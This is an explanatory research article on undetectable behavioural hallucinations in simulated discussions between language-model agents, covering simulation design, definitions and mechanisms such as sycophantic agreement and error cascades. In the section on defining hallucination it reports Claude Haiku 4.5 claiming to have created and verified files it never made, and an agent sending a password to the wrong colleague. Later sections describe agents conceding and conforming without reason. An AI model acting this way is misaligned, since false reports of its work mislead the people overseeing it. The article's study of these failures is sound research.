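# Behavioural hallucinations in simulated discussions between language-model agents, and why they are hard to detect

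## What is a simulated discussion, and why do researchers run one?

A simulated discussion is a text conversation in which language-model agents replace the human participants. A researcher gives each agent a character to play, lets the agents answer one another for a set number of turns, and then studies the transcript much as a social scientist would study a transcript of people talking. The practice grew out of agent-based modelling, an older method in which many simple programs follow fixed rules and the researcher looks for patterns in how they interact. Language-model agents act through free text, so nobody has to write the rules. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) named this kind of work synthetic discussion generation and described its ultimate aim as "representative insights for human discussions".

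### From predicted words to a participant

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, gives the example that after the words "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the output. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because the draw is random, the same starting text can lead to different continuations on different runs.

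Developers first train a language model on a large part of the web. At this stage it only continues text, and may answer a question with more questions. Developers next train it on instructions paired with good responses, and then on human judgements of which response is better. This later training produces an assistant that does what users ask, but it also rewards helpful, agreeable replies, which is a problem when the model has to play a stubborn person in an argument.

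The model keeps no memory between calls, so anything meant to influence its output has to be in the text it receives for that call. The context window is the maximum length of that text. An agent here is a language model that a surrounding program calls repeatedly, each time with instructions and some record of past events, so that it can act or speak over many turns. Elsewhere the word often implies tools such as web search, which a discussion seldom needs. For each comment, the program assembles the text, calls the model and records the reply as one participant's comment. A single model, called separately for each comment with a different introduction, can therefore produce a discussion in which seven people seem to remember a quarrel.

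That introduction contains the persona, the character the agent has to play, including its age, job, opinions and perhaps a role in the discussion. One common role is the facilitator. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, distinguish facilitation from moderation, which in computing usually means flagging or removing posts. A facilitator joins the conversation, typically to explain the rules, welcome newcomers, sum up key points or draw in someone who has said little, and uses warnings and bans only when milder moves fail.

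### One set-up from start to finish

Tsirmpas and colleagues built a simulation to study how well language models facilitate heated online discussions. Their program first draws personas from a public collection based on US census data. Each persona has a username, age, gender, sexual orientation, demographic group, education, employment, political alignment and a few personality traits. The researchers added a random occupation to every employed persona because they found that this made the discussions more varied. They also told some participants to be antagonistic, since models trained to be agreeable rarely start arguments. The same model plays everyone in a given discussion, including the facilitator.

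The discussion opens with a real human comment from Reddit. The researchers chose from a collection of Reddit discussions that had escalated. The comment steers the agents towards a contentious topic and lacks the politeness of model-written text. From then on, each agent receives only its instructions, its persona and the last three comments.

The program chooses who speaks next, because agents that are told they may stay silent still reply almost every time. For the first two turns, it picks a participant at random. From the third turn on, it returns to whoever spoke before the last speaker with probability 0.4, and otherwise picks at random among everyone except the last speaker.

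Suppose the rule is applied to seven participants, A to G. On turn 1 each has a one in seven chance of speaking, and the draw picks C. Turn 2 is again open to all seven, including C, and the draw picks F. On turn 3 the last speaker is F and the one before is C. C returns directly with probability 0.4, but C is also among the six candidates in the random draw, which adds 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. C therefore has a 0.5 chance of speaking, while A, B, D, E and G have 0.1 each and F has none. Suppose C speaks. On turn 4 F has the 0.5 chance, but the random draw is used and picks A. On turn 5 the last speaker is A and the one before is C, so C has a 0.5 chance again and F's chance has dropped to 0.1.

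The rule produces short exchanges between two participants that others interrupt. The researchers chose 0.4 by trial and error. Higher values tended to give debates among only two or three participants, and lower values gave little interaction. They had no human data to match, because people who read a thread and decide not to post leave no trace. The order of speakers in these transcripts is therefore a design choice, not evidence of how people take turns.

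When there is a facilitator, it can comment after every participant or decline by returning an empty comment. Its comments go into the same running record, so if it speaks every time, two of the three comments the next participant sees are from the facilitator and only one is from another participant. Anything older reaches that participant only if someone repeats it. Tsirmpas and colleagues report that notable events, such as a provocation, do get passed on this way, but that finer details get lost when a participant waits long for a turn.

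A discussion runs for 15 turns, which gives 15 comments without a facilitator and up to 30 with one. The researchers ran 30 discussions for each configuration, which paired one of six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with one of four conditions: no facilitator, a facilitator with minimal instructions, or a facilitator following one of two sets of guidelines written for people. That makes 24 configurations, 720 discussions and 18,900 comments. They varied the personas and opening comments between discussions so that a difference between two configurations would not depend on one group of characters or one topic.

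### The price of a discussion

The plainest motive for all this is money. Tsirmpas and colleagues estimated what a single discussion costs in three ways:

| Who takes part | Estimated cost per discussion | Estimated cost of all their final experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | $9.31 | $16,758 |
| A commercial model (OpenAI's GPT-5 series) | about $0.25 | $446 |
| Small models on a local computer | about $0.005 | $9.80 |

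The human figure assumes seven people who each spend five minutes at $12 an hour. That is $1 each, or $1.33 with the recruitment platform's 33% fee, for a total of $9.31. Five minutes looks short for reading a thread of this length and writing a couple of considered replies, so the real cost would probably be higher. The commercial figure is too high because it assumes comments of 294 words, whereas comments in the main dataset average about 54. At that length, the same calculation gives roughly six cents. None of the figures includes the trial runs before the final experiments, which the researchers say could have raised their total spending five- to tenfold. Still, no plausible correction would close the roughly thousandfold cost gap between people and small local models, so a research group that could pay for a few dozen human discussions can generate thousands of simulated ones.

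Researchers also run simulations for practical and ethical reasons besides cost. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) add that representative samples of people are hard to recruit, and that those who decline to answer may differ from those who agree. They also suggest that simulations might explore historical or future conditions that no experimenter can create. Barolo points out that trying a new recommendation algorithm or moderation policy on a live platform can harm its users.

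### What researchers use them for

The most cautious use of simulated discussions is as pilot experiments. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, asked whether AI participants can improve online conversation, and began with simulations based on real Reddit discussions in four subject areas. A real thread runs only once, but in a simulation the researchers could restart it with different participants and compare the results. They recognised that simulations could not show how people respond to an AI participant, so they also ran a four-day experiment with 221 students. In that experiment, the share of participants who got no reply fell from 63% in human-only discussions to 27% with generic AI agents and 21% with agents that had personas. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a narrower pilot, without any discussion, in which researchers read the reasoning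 of simulated respondents to check whether people from different demographic groups would understand a survey question in the same way. The researchers can then revise the question before any person answers it.

Others test platform designs. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 agents a feed of real Twitter posts and compared several ways to get more attention for reliable news. Inserting two news posts at random places in the feed raised engagement with news from 0.03 to 0.23 actions per step, and placing the same two posts near the top raised it to 1.6. The agents react to a feed and hardly converse, but researchers run these simulations for the same reason as simulated discussions, to find a promising design at low cost before paying for a human trial. Li and colleagues compared their results with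 one human study and found effects in the same direction. The comparison covered only the effect of inserting posts, so the most striking result, the advantage of placing them near the top, has not yet been checked against human data.

In negotiation studies, the agents stand for organisations. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) trained copies of a model on the 2019 manifestos of Flemish parties and had three of these copies negotiate a coalition agreement over 22 policy topics. A fourth agent played the formateur, the politician who leads the talks and drafts the text. The researchers then compared the draft with the agreement the real parties adopted in 2019. Clauses they could trace to a manifesto tended to have a counterpart in the real agreement, while clauses with no traceable source did not. The underlying model dates from years after the election,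 so it may have learned part of the outcome from its training text.

Opinion research is the most demanding use of a simulated discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) write that a policymaker would want a debate among simulated citizens to preview which arguments a proposal raises, which groups might side together, where disagreement persists and how views shift once people have heard the other side. They set up rooms of six agents with Korean personas, three on each side of a policy question, and had them debate for three rounds.

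Finally, transcripts can serve as training data for other models. *When2Speak* (2026) presents synthetic conversations among two to six speakers, meant to teach a model when to speak and when to stay quiet. A single model writes each whole conversation from a specification, without separate agents taking turns. Tsirmpas and colleagues also released their discussions partly to help train better facilitators, though they advise filtering them first.

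### From the transcript to people

These uses rest on inferences of very different strength. Anthis and colleagues define a social simulation by the strongest inference, that the data can be used as if it came from human research subjects. If 30 simulated discussions under one style of facilitation turn out calmer than 30 under another, a researcher would like to conclude that people would also quarrel less under the first style. That conclusion follows only if the facilitator's actions calmed the agents and people with the same characters would react similarly. For deliberation, Jang and colleagues turn this into two conditions. The agents must reproduce how opinions are spread across the groups they represent, and their conclusions must result from what they say to one another. If the second condition fails, a transcript may show agents changing their minds during a debate even though the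 debate didn't cause the change.

Researchers can also make more modest claims based on simulations. Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than chasing a false one. Tsirmpas and colleagues' main conclusion is about the facilitator, which intervened after nearly every comment, and they argue that this result does not depend on realistic participants. Their argument is partly reasonable, since a platform could deploy the same model as its facilitator. But the facilitator was responding to other agents' text, and it might respond differently to people's comments.

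Tsirmpas and colleagues list known problems with simulated participants, including bias, excessive agreeableness and "undetectable behavioral hallucinations", a phrase they take from earlier work. They also don't use human-sounding text as a test of quality, because models train on human text and can imitate it without imitating how people behave. An agent may drop its persona's convictions halfway through a discussion in a well-written comment, even though nothing in the conversation explains the change. A researcher who counts that comment as a change of mind then has a wrong result and can't detect the error from the transcript.

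## What counts as a behavioural hallucination?

Tsirmpas and colleagues don't define "undetectable behavioral hallucinations", and they cite only one essay for the phrase, *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* (Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski, 2024). That essay doesn't contain the words "undetectable" or "behavioural hallucination". Rossi and colleagues make a more cautious argument and don't say what kind of error in an agent's behaviour would count as a hallucination.

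### The origin of the phrase

Rossi and colleagues reviewed studies that used language models in place of people, as simulated agents, experimental subjects, or survey and interview respondents. None of the studies mentioned hallucination. Rossi and colleagues suggest this is because the word usually means convincing but factually incorrect information, and a researcher who has a model play a voter isn't trying to retrieve a fact. When the simulated voter says she distrusts the city council, there is no real voter whose opinion the model could misreport.

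Rossi and colleagues argue that the problem matters anyway. Earlier research had traced hallucinations to a model's over-reliance on memorised sentences and on statistical patterns in its training text, and a model can rely too much on both even when a question has no factual answer. They see three possible consequences for generated data. First, a hallucinated response would be perfectly believable and, since it refers to no fact, "harder to identify". Second, it might be difficult to make a model reason in ways that its training text doesn't support. Third, this might be more difficult for some simulated groups of people than for others, so a model playing both sides of a dispute could portray one side well and the other badly.

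The rest of the essay by Rossi and colleagues adds little on this point. They name hallucination, along with commercial updates to the models, as a reason why a prompt may not produce the same data twice. They mention "intersectional hallucination", a term from other work for strange combinations of demographic traits in generated data. They also write that nobody has proposed solid ways to measure several of the problems they raise, such as how well models represent particular groups. This is the closest they come to calling anything undetectable, but the lack of a method in 2024 doesn't show that one is impossible. They ran no test in which anyone tried to find hallucinated responses, so "harder to identify" was a reasoned expectation about responses. Tsirmpas and colleagues turned it into a stronger claim about behaviour.

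### Wrong about what?

A response that refers to no fact can't be factually incorrect, so the usual definition of hallucination misses the case that worries Rossi and colleagues. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that can cover it. In its example, a model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who tests general knowledge would call it correct.

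Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the word "hallucination" has already chosen what counts as true (the reference), which part of the reference the model can see (the view), and which source to trust when two disagree (the conflict policy). Given these choices and the model's input, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. A claim that nobody can evaluate is unknown and does not count as a hallucination.

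Researchers differ in what they check an agent's actions against when deciding whether it has hallucinated. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate websites, office software and code. It counts an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the interaction or what the agent currently observes. In one case, an agent has to message two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. After it writes to Mike, its attempt to open Mark's chat fails and Mike's chat stays on the screen. The agent carries on as if the switch had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. In another case, which is closer to a discussion, an agent is asking a colleague for permission to delete some files when she raises a question that its task doesn't cover. It answers "1-2 weeks" with no basis for the estimate. The paper distinguishes hallucinations,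 such as clicking a button that doesn't exist, from ordinary mistakes, such as opening the wrong page because the agent doesn't know the software.

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) had agents do office tasks by writing code, and logged every command and reply. Their labelling scheme has one category for claiming an action that is absent from the log and another for citing information that is in neither the log nor the instructions. It also distinguishes inventing something from forgetting it and from guessing without checking. In one run, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a shared collection of files, called a hub, in an online storage service. It tried the wrong commands and got empty replies, but reported that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result. Anyone with the log can show that none of this happened.

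*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) sorts errors by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation or communication. Memorisation and communication errors resemble what can go wrong in a discussion, where an agent may rely on a fabricated memory or pass fabricated information to other agents. But a remark that an agent invents and attributes to someone else fits both types, and a reader of the transcript can't tell at which stage it arose. Sorting errors by the reference a comment is checked against avoids this problem because it requires only the comment and the reference.

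For simulated people, the nearest earlier term is "simulation hallucination", from *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?* (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). Xiao and colleagues gave models long profiles of television characters and asked multiple-choice questions about them. Every question included the option that the profile held too little information to answer, which was sometimes correct. GPT-4, the best of the 2023 models they tested, got 97% to 100% of the questions right when the profile held the answer. When it didn't, accuracy fell to 59% for questions about social roles, 47% for fixed traits such as age, and 6% for relationships. An older model, GPT-3.5, played Homer Simpson and said he was Christian, although the profile gave no evidence of it. The answer fits the cartoon, in which Homer goes to church, and counts as an error only because Xiao and colleagues chose the profile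 as their reference.

### Four references for a discussion

These definitions suggest defining a behavioural hallucination in a simulated discussion as conduct that is plausible but not warranted by the agent's reference. Requiring plausibility excludes failures that anyone would notice. For example, when Tsirmpas and colleagues tried to steer models towards specific toxic behaviour, the models tended to reply that, as AI language models, they could not produce harmful text. Whether conduct is warranted depends on which of four references the researcher has in mind.

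| Reference | Example of a violation | What a check requires | Does the researcher have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | A participant with no children describes her son's school | The text of the persona | Yes, but it leaves most things open |
| Conversation so far | A participant cites a remark that nobody made | The full transcript | Yes |
| Instructions and surroundings | A participant reports a vote that never took place | The prompts and the program's log | Yes, if the researcher saved them |
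| The people the agent stands for | Participants give way far more often than comparable people do | Data from such people in the same situation | Rarely |

A persona is usually a few lines long and doesn't cover most of what comes up in a discussion. Xiao and colleagues' rule, under which a model should respond that the profile doesn't contain the answer, suits a quiz but would badly disrupt a conversation. Tsirmpas and colleagues regard invented stories as a benefit of giving agents a background. In one of their transcripts, a participant supports an argument by claiming decades of experience as a doctor. A better test is whether the conduct contradicts the persona. Claiming decades as a doctor would contradict the persona of a 24-year-old, but would only add a detail to that of a 60-year-old with no stated job. Gradual change is harder to judge because an agent can drift a long way without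 any one comment contradicting its profile. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) cites earlier work in which personas drifted from their assigned characteristics over an interaction.

The conversation is the easiest reference to check against because the researcher has all of it. Tsirmpas and colleagues made a small check of this kind. They printed an excerpt in which participants address a user who doesn't appear in it, and noted that this user was part of the discussion and "not a hallucination".

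However, the agent may see less of the conversation than the researcher does. For example, an agent that sees only the last three comments may contradict something from turn 2. Zhang and colleagues list lost history as a cause of wrong actions, not hallucinated ones. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the contradiction can still be a hallucination, since a claim can be false even if the model had no access to the truth. Their definition is more useful to someone who treats the transcript as data, because the false claim distorts the result whatever the agent could see, although what it could see matters for explaining the error.

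Instructions and surroundings include the rules, the platform and any events that the program simulates. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023), agents on a simulated bomb-disposal team sometimes claimed to know a bomb's defusal sequence without having inspected the bomb. The researchers could check these claims against the game's record of every bomb. In most discussions, the program simulates much less. In another of Tsirmpas and colleagues' transcripts, a participant complains that "it's been days" and the group is still going in circles. Unless the program gave the discussion a date and a duration, the claim about days is neither true nor false, and it may be ordinary exaggeration.

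The people an agent stands for are the hardest reference to use. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) defines authentic human behaviour as interaction patterns that approximate the statistical and psychological properties of human communication, such as diverse roles, emotional variability and topic shifts. These properties describe many comments by many people, so they can't be used to judge a single comment.

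*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) properly checks agents' behaviour against people's by reconstructing the procedure of a published human study, running it with agents and comparing the effects in the two groups, one hypothesis at a time. This can show that agents as a group react differently from people, but not which agent went wrong at which turn.

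Such a check also needs a human study of the same situation, and many researchers turn to simulation because they don't have one. Even a published finding may be a poor guide. Rossi and colleagues point out that some established results in psychology and economics have failed to replicate. A model that reproduces such a result may be reflecting people's beliefs about human behaviour, learned from its training text. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) therefore calls validating simulation results a major open question.

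### An example: the car ban

Suppose a city plans to ban private cars from its centre, and a researcher has seven agents discuss the plan for 15 turns. One agent plays Robert, a 54-year-old electrician who drives to jobs in the centre and firmly opposes the ban. Another plays Leila, who supports it. Robert argues against the ban at turns 2 and 5. Leila comments at turns 3 and 7, both times about air quality near her children's school. Nobody mentions access for tradespeople in the first eight turns. At turn 9, however, Robert writes that Leila made a fair point earlier about tradespeople keeping their access, and that on those terms he could live with the ban, though he still dislikes it.

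The comment reads well because it is polite, responds to another participant by name, and gives a reason that would matter to an electrician. But it also contains an invented remark and a concession, which pose very different problems for the researcher.

The researcher can check the invented remark against the eight earlier comments. Neither Leila nor anyone else wrote about tradespeople, so the claim is false. The check doesn't require a theory of how electricians think or how people argue.

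The available material doesn't show whether Robert's concession is warranted. His persona includes his opposition to the ban but doesn't rule out a change of mind. The conversation contains arguments for the ban, and people sometimes give way to arguments. To judge whether Robert should have given way, the researcher would need to know how often comparable people do so after eight comments like these. Without that knowledge, the concession is what Liu and colleagues call "unknown". The false citation doesn't settle the question either, because a person can change his mind for one reason and then give another.

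Now suppose Leila really had made the remark about tradespeople. Every claim in Robert's comment would then be true, and the transcript would look like a clear case of persuasion. But the agent might have conceded no matter what anyone wrote, for instance because its training rewarded agreement. This version is more likely to mislead the researcher because there is no false citation to raise suspicion.

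The researcher could make the concession checkable by stating in the persona that Robert will never accept the ban. Any concession would then contradict the persona. But if the study is meant to find out whether discussion softens opposition, this instruction would fix Robert's answer in advance. The persona has to leave him free to change his mind, which makes a concession hard to check.

### Deception, bias and chance

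Robert's comment need not be deceptive. Deceiving people means trying to make them believe something one thinks is false, and a transcript doesn't show what the model thought was true, if anything. Whether the comment is a hallucination also depends on the agent's instructions. If the researcher had told the agent to misquote its opponents, the character would be lying, but the agent would be doing what it was told, so the invented remark would not be a hallucination.

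A stable bias shifts results in the same direction across many runs. Rossi and colleagues distinguish it from hallucination. They cite evidence that models express views that differ from those of many demographic groups in the United States, even when the prompt names the group to represent. Bias can cause behavioural hallucinations, since a model that favours car bans will make some agents playing opponents of a ban concede without good reason.

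When the reference is a human population, though, a researcher may be able to measure only bias. Suppose that 10 in 100 people like Robert would concede, while 40 in 100 agents playing him do. About 30 of the agents' concessions are too many, but nobody can tell which 30, so the researcher can't identify any particular concession as a hallucination.

Chance also makes runs differ. Robert may complain about parking in one run and about lost customers in another, and both complaints suit his persona. This variation is harmless and even welcome, because people with the same background also argue differently. It becomes a problem only when it produces behaviour that the reference doesn't warrant. Rossi and colleagues blur this distinction somewhat when they give the "hallucinatory nature" of language models as a reason why results fail to repeat. Hallucination doesn't always make results vary,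 since an agent can hallucinate in the same way every time.

### Objections to the term

One could object that this stretches the word too far. Liu and colleagues trace how its meaning has widened since it was first used in machine translation, for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to statements that a document didn't support, even if those statements were true. Later it came to cover factual errors in general, and then the actions of agents. If it now covers an electrician's change of mind, it may mean little more than "error". Lin and colleagues' general definition is already almost that broad, since it includes any "fictitious or erroneous operations" that stem from overconfidence.

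The history also gives part of the answer. Early uses of "hallucination" concerned faithfulness to a given text, and a persona and a transcript are both given texts. Robert's invented remark is therefore a hallucination in a sense very close to the original.

The word "hallucination" fits the concession less well. Liu and colleagues reserve it for false claims and separate hallucinations from errors of planning or reward. Saying that one could live with a ban is hardly a claim about the world, and if the agent gave way because its training rewarded agreement, "reward error" might be the better name. The objection is right to that extent. A common term is still useful in practice because both errors can occur in the same comment, and a researcher who codes that comment as successful persuasion includes both in the data. The broad term does little harm as long as its users always name the reference.

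People are inconsistent too. They misremember who said what, contradict themselves and give in because they are tired, so an agent that never did these things would be a poor imitation of a person. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is hallucinating. It has to be compared with how often people are inconsistent, and in what circumstances.

It also means that the same comment can count as a hallucination under one reference but not under another. Robert's citation of Leila is false when checked against the conversation, but it might be a normal slip of memory by the standard of human behaviour. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which reference takes priority, which is where Liu and colleagues' conflict policy is useful. In a study of which arguments persuade people, the transcript should take priority, since the false citation would credit Leila with an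 argument she never made. Human data should take priority in a study of how people misremember conversations, because an agent with perfect recall would be unrealistic.

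## How do these errors arise and spread over many turns?

Robert's comment at turn 9 doesn't show why the agent wrote it. The agent could have conceded because its training rewarded agreement, and invented the remark because its persona contained little detail. The design of the program could be why no other agent objects. Researchers have tested some of these mechanisms, though mostly on factual questions and without personas, while others are still conjecture.

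### Speaking whenever asked

Tsirmpas and colleagues tested whether agents would stay silent when the prompt before each comment gave them that option. The agents replied 97.3% of the time. Four of the six models replied every time, and the model that replied least often, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, did so 84.3% of the time.

The researchers blame training, because developers build these models as chat assistants, which have to answer whenever a user writes. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare the same model before and after assistant training. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), a paper on agents for the party game Werewolf, similarly argues that developers have to model or teach appropriate silence because it doesn't come with general language ability.

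*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had 89 people hold 35 typed group conversations, write messages that would have helped their group, and mark when each message should have appeared. Fifteen language models then read the conversations one turn at a time and chose when to post the same messages. They posted too early for every participant in 46.4% of cases and too late for every participant in only 1.0%. Outsiders who did the same task were too early in 39.7% of cases, so much of the problem is that nobody can foresee where a conversation will go. But the models hardly considered waiting. Of the reasons they gave for posting, 92.8% were that the message fitted the current topic, and only 0.14% involved considering a later moment.

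These were helpful facts rather than opinions voiced in character, so the link to behavioural hallucination is an inference. A person who is unconvinced but tired of arguing can stop replying, but an agent that always replies has to write something. Once it has used up the arguments its persona supports, it can repeat itself, invent new material or give way. The last two may well be unwarranted.

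### Agreeing too readily

Training for agreeableness may also pull the positions of simulated participants together. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two agents debate 362 topics from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. One agent played an evidence-focused analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist. The debates had a neutral moderator, and nobody told the agents to agree. Reza then converted their final positions into numerical representations of meaning and measured how similar these were, using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

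Reza interprets this as a natural tendency towards consensus. The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because two statements on opposite sides of a question can also score high if they share much of their subject and vocabulary. The increase from three rounds to seven was also small, at about a seventh of the spread between debates. In a second experiment, two agents with contrarian personas ended up with much more scattered scores, but they ran on a different model, which may explain part of the difference. Reza didn't compare the agents with people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) did so by replaying 100 human groups, and found too much agreement among its agents.

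Agents can also express agreement without changing their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents answer 50 opinion questions separately and then debate them. When agents were told to seek common ground, between 70.7% and 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, depending on the models in the group. When they were told to challenge the other side, between 9.5% and 19.3% did. Yet in every type of group, over 92% of the agents' final answers were the same as their first ones. The instructions therefore greatly changed how agreeable the debate sounded but had little effect on the agents' final answers. A researcher who counts friendly replies as persuasion would see a lot of it in debates where few answers changed.

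It is unclear whether training causes these errors. *SimBench* (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow instructions. Base models tended to predict human answers better on questions that divide people, and instruction-tuned models on questions where most people agree. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. In every pair, the instruction-tuned model's reply was closer in meaning to the message it answered, but the study couldn't identify which part of the training was responsible.

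Agents can also move away from consensus, depending on how their model was trained. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) used four models tuned on social-media data. Average consensus fell over the simulation for three of them and rose slightly for the fourth. Two of the four were built on the same Llama model and still behaved quite differently, so a result obtained with one model may not hold for another.

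### Changes of mind that need no persuasion

An agent may switch to another agent's position because of that agent's argument, or simply because the program asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, designed an experiment to separate these two causes.

Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o each answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects without seeing the others' answers. They kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, they made three separate calls that started from the agent's own first answer and asked it to reconsider.

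| Condition | What the agent sees besides the question | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Its own first answer | 37.0% |
| Others' answers | The same, plus the answers of the other four | 46.9% |
| Others' reasoning | The same, plus the reasoning behind those answers | 50.6% |

The conditions run in parallel, so no call receives another's output. If the agent changes its answer when it sees the others' answers but keeps it when alone, their answers probably caused the change. If it changes its answer in both conditions, it might have done so even without seeing theirs.

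Hao and colleagues set aside the 1,923 cases in which the agent had changed its answer alone, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of the 46.9% to the other agents. In 960 of the remaining 3,277 cases (29.3%, or about 18% of all 5,200 cases), the agent switched to an answer that another agent had given, which they call strict conformity. A further 487 agents changed their answers only after they also saw the others' reasoning. Conformity was not always harmful, since 349 of the 960 switches corrected a wrong answer, while 295 replaced a right one.

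The 37% figure varies between models. Hao and colleagues gave two other models the same 4,900 questions and retested each on those where its own copies disagreed. When alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The wording of the prompt also matters. On another test, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to "reconsider" and 8.8% when asked to answer again. A single solo call doesn't prove that an answer is stable, so some of the 29.3% may still be due to chance. Qian's agents, which debated opinions and could see their own earlier arguments, switched far less often.

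The experiment had one round of contact, no personas and questions with correct answers, so its rates don't apply to a debate about a car ban, but its design can be reused. A researcher could rerun Robert's turn 9 with his persona and his own earlier comments but without the other participants' comments. If he concedes about as often then, their arguments didn't persuade him.

### Filling the gaps in a persona

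Robert's persona doesn't specify what might change his mind or how he treats people who disagree with him, so the model has to supply these details. The obvious source is whatever is common in its training text. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem in agents that lack critical information at the start and fill the gap with built-in biases or assumptions. This could explain the invented remark. Arguments about car bans usually cover access for tradespeople, so the model may have produced that point and then attributed it to Leila.

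This mechanism is a reasonable guess, but the experimental evidence for it is indirect. Tsirmpas and colleagues ran discussions with and without personas, measured how much the comments in each repeated one another's wording, and compared the results with human discussions on Reddit. Personas brought all six models closer to the human pattern, but the gap shrank by only 2% for one model and by 34% at best. The measure also covers only wording, so it can miss a stereotyped argument that participants repeat in different words and count different arguments as repetition because they are worded similarly. The mechanism still needs a direct test that gives an agent increasingly detailed personas and counts its unwarranted moves with each one.

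### Passing errors on

Once Robert's comment is in the record, it becomes input for the other participants. Suppose the next one writes that, since tradespeople will keep their access, the group should discuss delivery vans. That reply makes sense as an answer to Robert, but it also turns an invented remark into a shared assumption, and a third participant now has two comments that support it. Lin and colleagues list this as one cause of hallucination in groups of agents, where one agent passes on wrong information as if it were reliable and errors can build up over several steps. Their survey covers possible causes but doesn't measure how often this happens.

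In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination in factual claims. They ran 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question. Each later agent received the question and all previous answers, then wrote a revised answer. The researchers split each of the 1,250 answers into single claims, compared these with reference facts, and also had an LLM judge assess them. This produced a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

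On average, errors shrank along the chain. In the three-agent chains, the error score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, scored separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. This was because later agents removed some correct details along with the errors. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% persisted as errors and 7.3% got worse. Most of the rest disappeared from the answer.

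Revision seems to help, but probably by less than these averages suggest. In the main experiment, each model's average score is identical to the average for its position, so GPT-5.3 apparently wrote every first answer and Llama every third one. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred only because Llama scores better on this measure. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was between 0.326 and 0.338, still well below the 0.418 it averaged when it went first.

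Errors are harder to correct in a simulated discussion. The agents in the chains were asked to improve an answer, and their models had learned a good deal about photosynthesis. Participants in a discussion don't have that task, and they couldn't use general knowledge to check whether Leila mentioned tradespeople. Jamshidi and colleagues' results contradict the idea that errors always grow as agents pass them on, but they don't show that a discussion would remove an invented remark or an unwarranted concession.

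An error may also spread more easily when it comes with an argument. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues showed agents a wrong answer from a single peer. GPT-4o adopted it in 64.4% of cases when the peer gave no reasons and in 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. The rate rose from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers had picked cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so these rates overstate what would happen in ordinary debate, but the increase appeared in all three models. Robert's comment also comes with an argument, which is another reason it reads well.

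### Losing the evidence

A participant can object to a false claim about the conversation only if the relevant comments are still in its context. Suppose the car-ban discussion uses the three-comment window of Tsirmpas and colleagues, and Leila commented at turns 3 and 7. The agent that speaks at turn 10 is given turns 7, 8 and 9, which include Robert's claim but only one of the two comments that could refute it. At turn 11, both of Leila's comments are gone. In a human group, Leila would be the most likely to point out that she never mentioned tradespeople, but at turn 11 even the agent playing her has no record of what she wrote.

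At turn 13, Robert's comment also drops out of view. If nobody has repeated the claim, the error is gone from the discussion, so a short window can stop errors as well as protect them. If someone has repeated it, later participants see only the repetition and can't tell where the claim came from.

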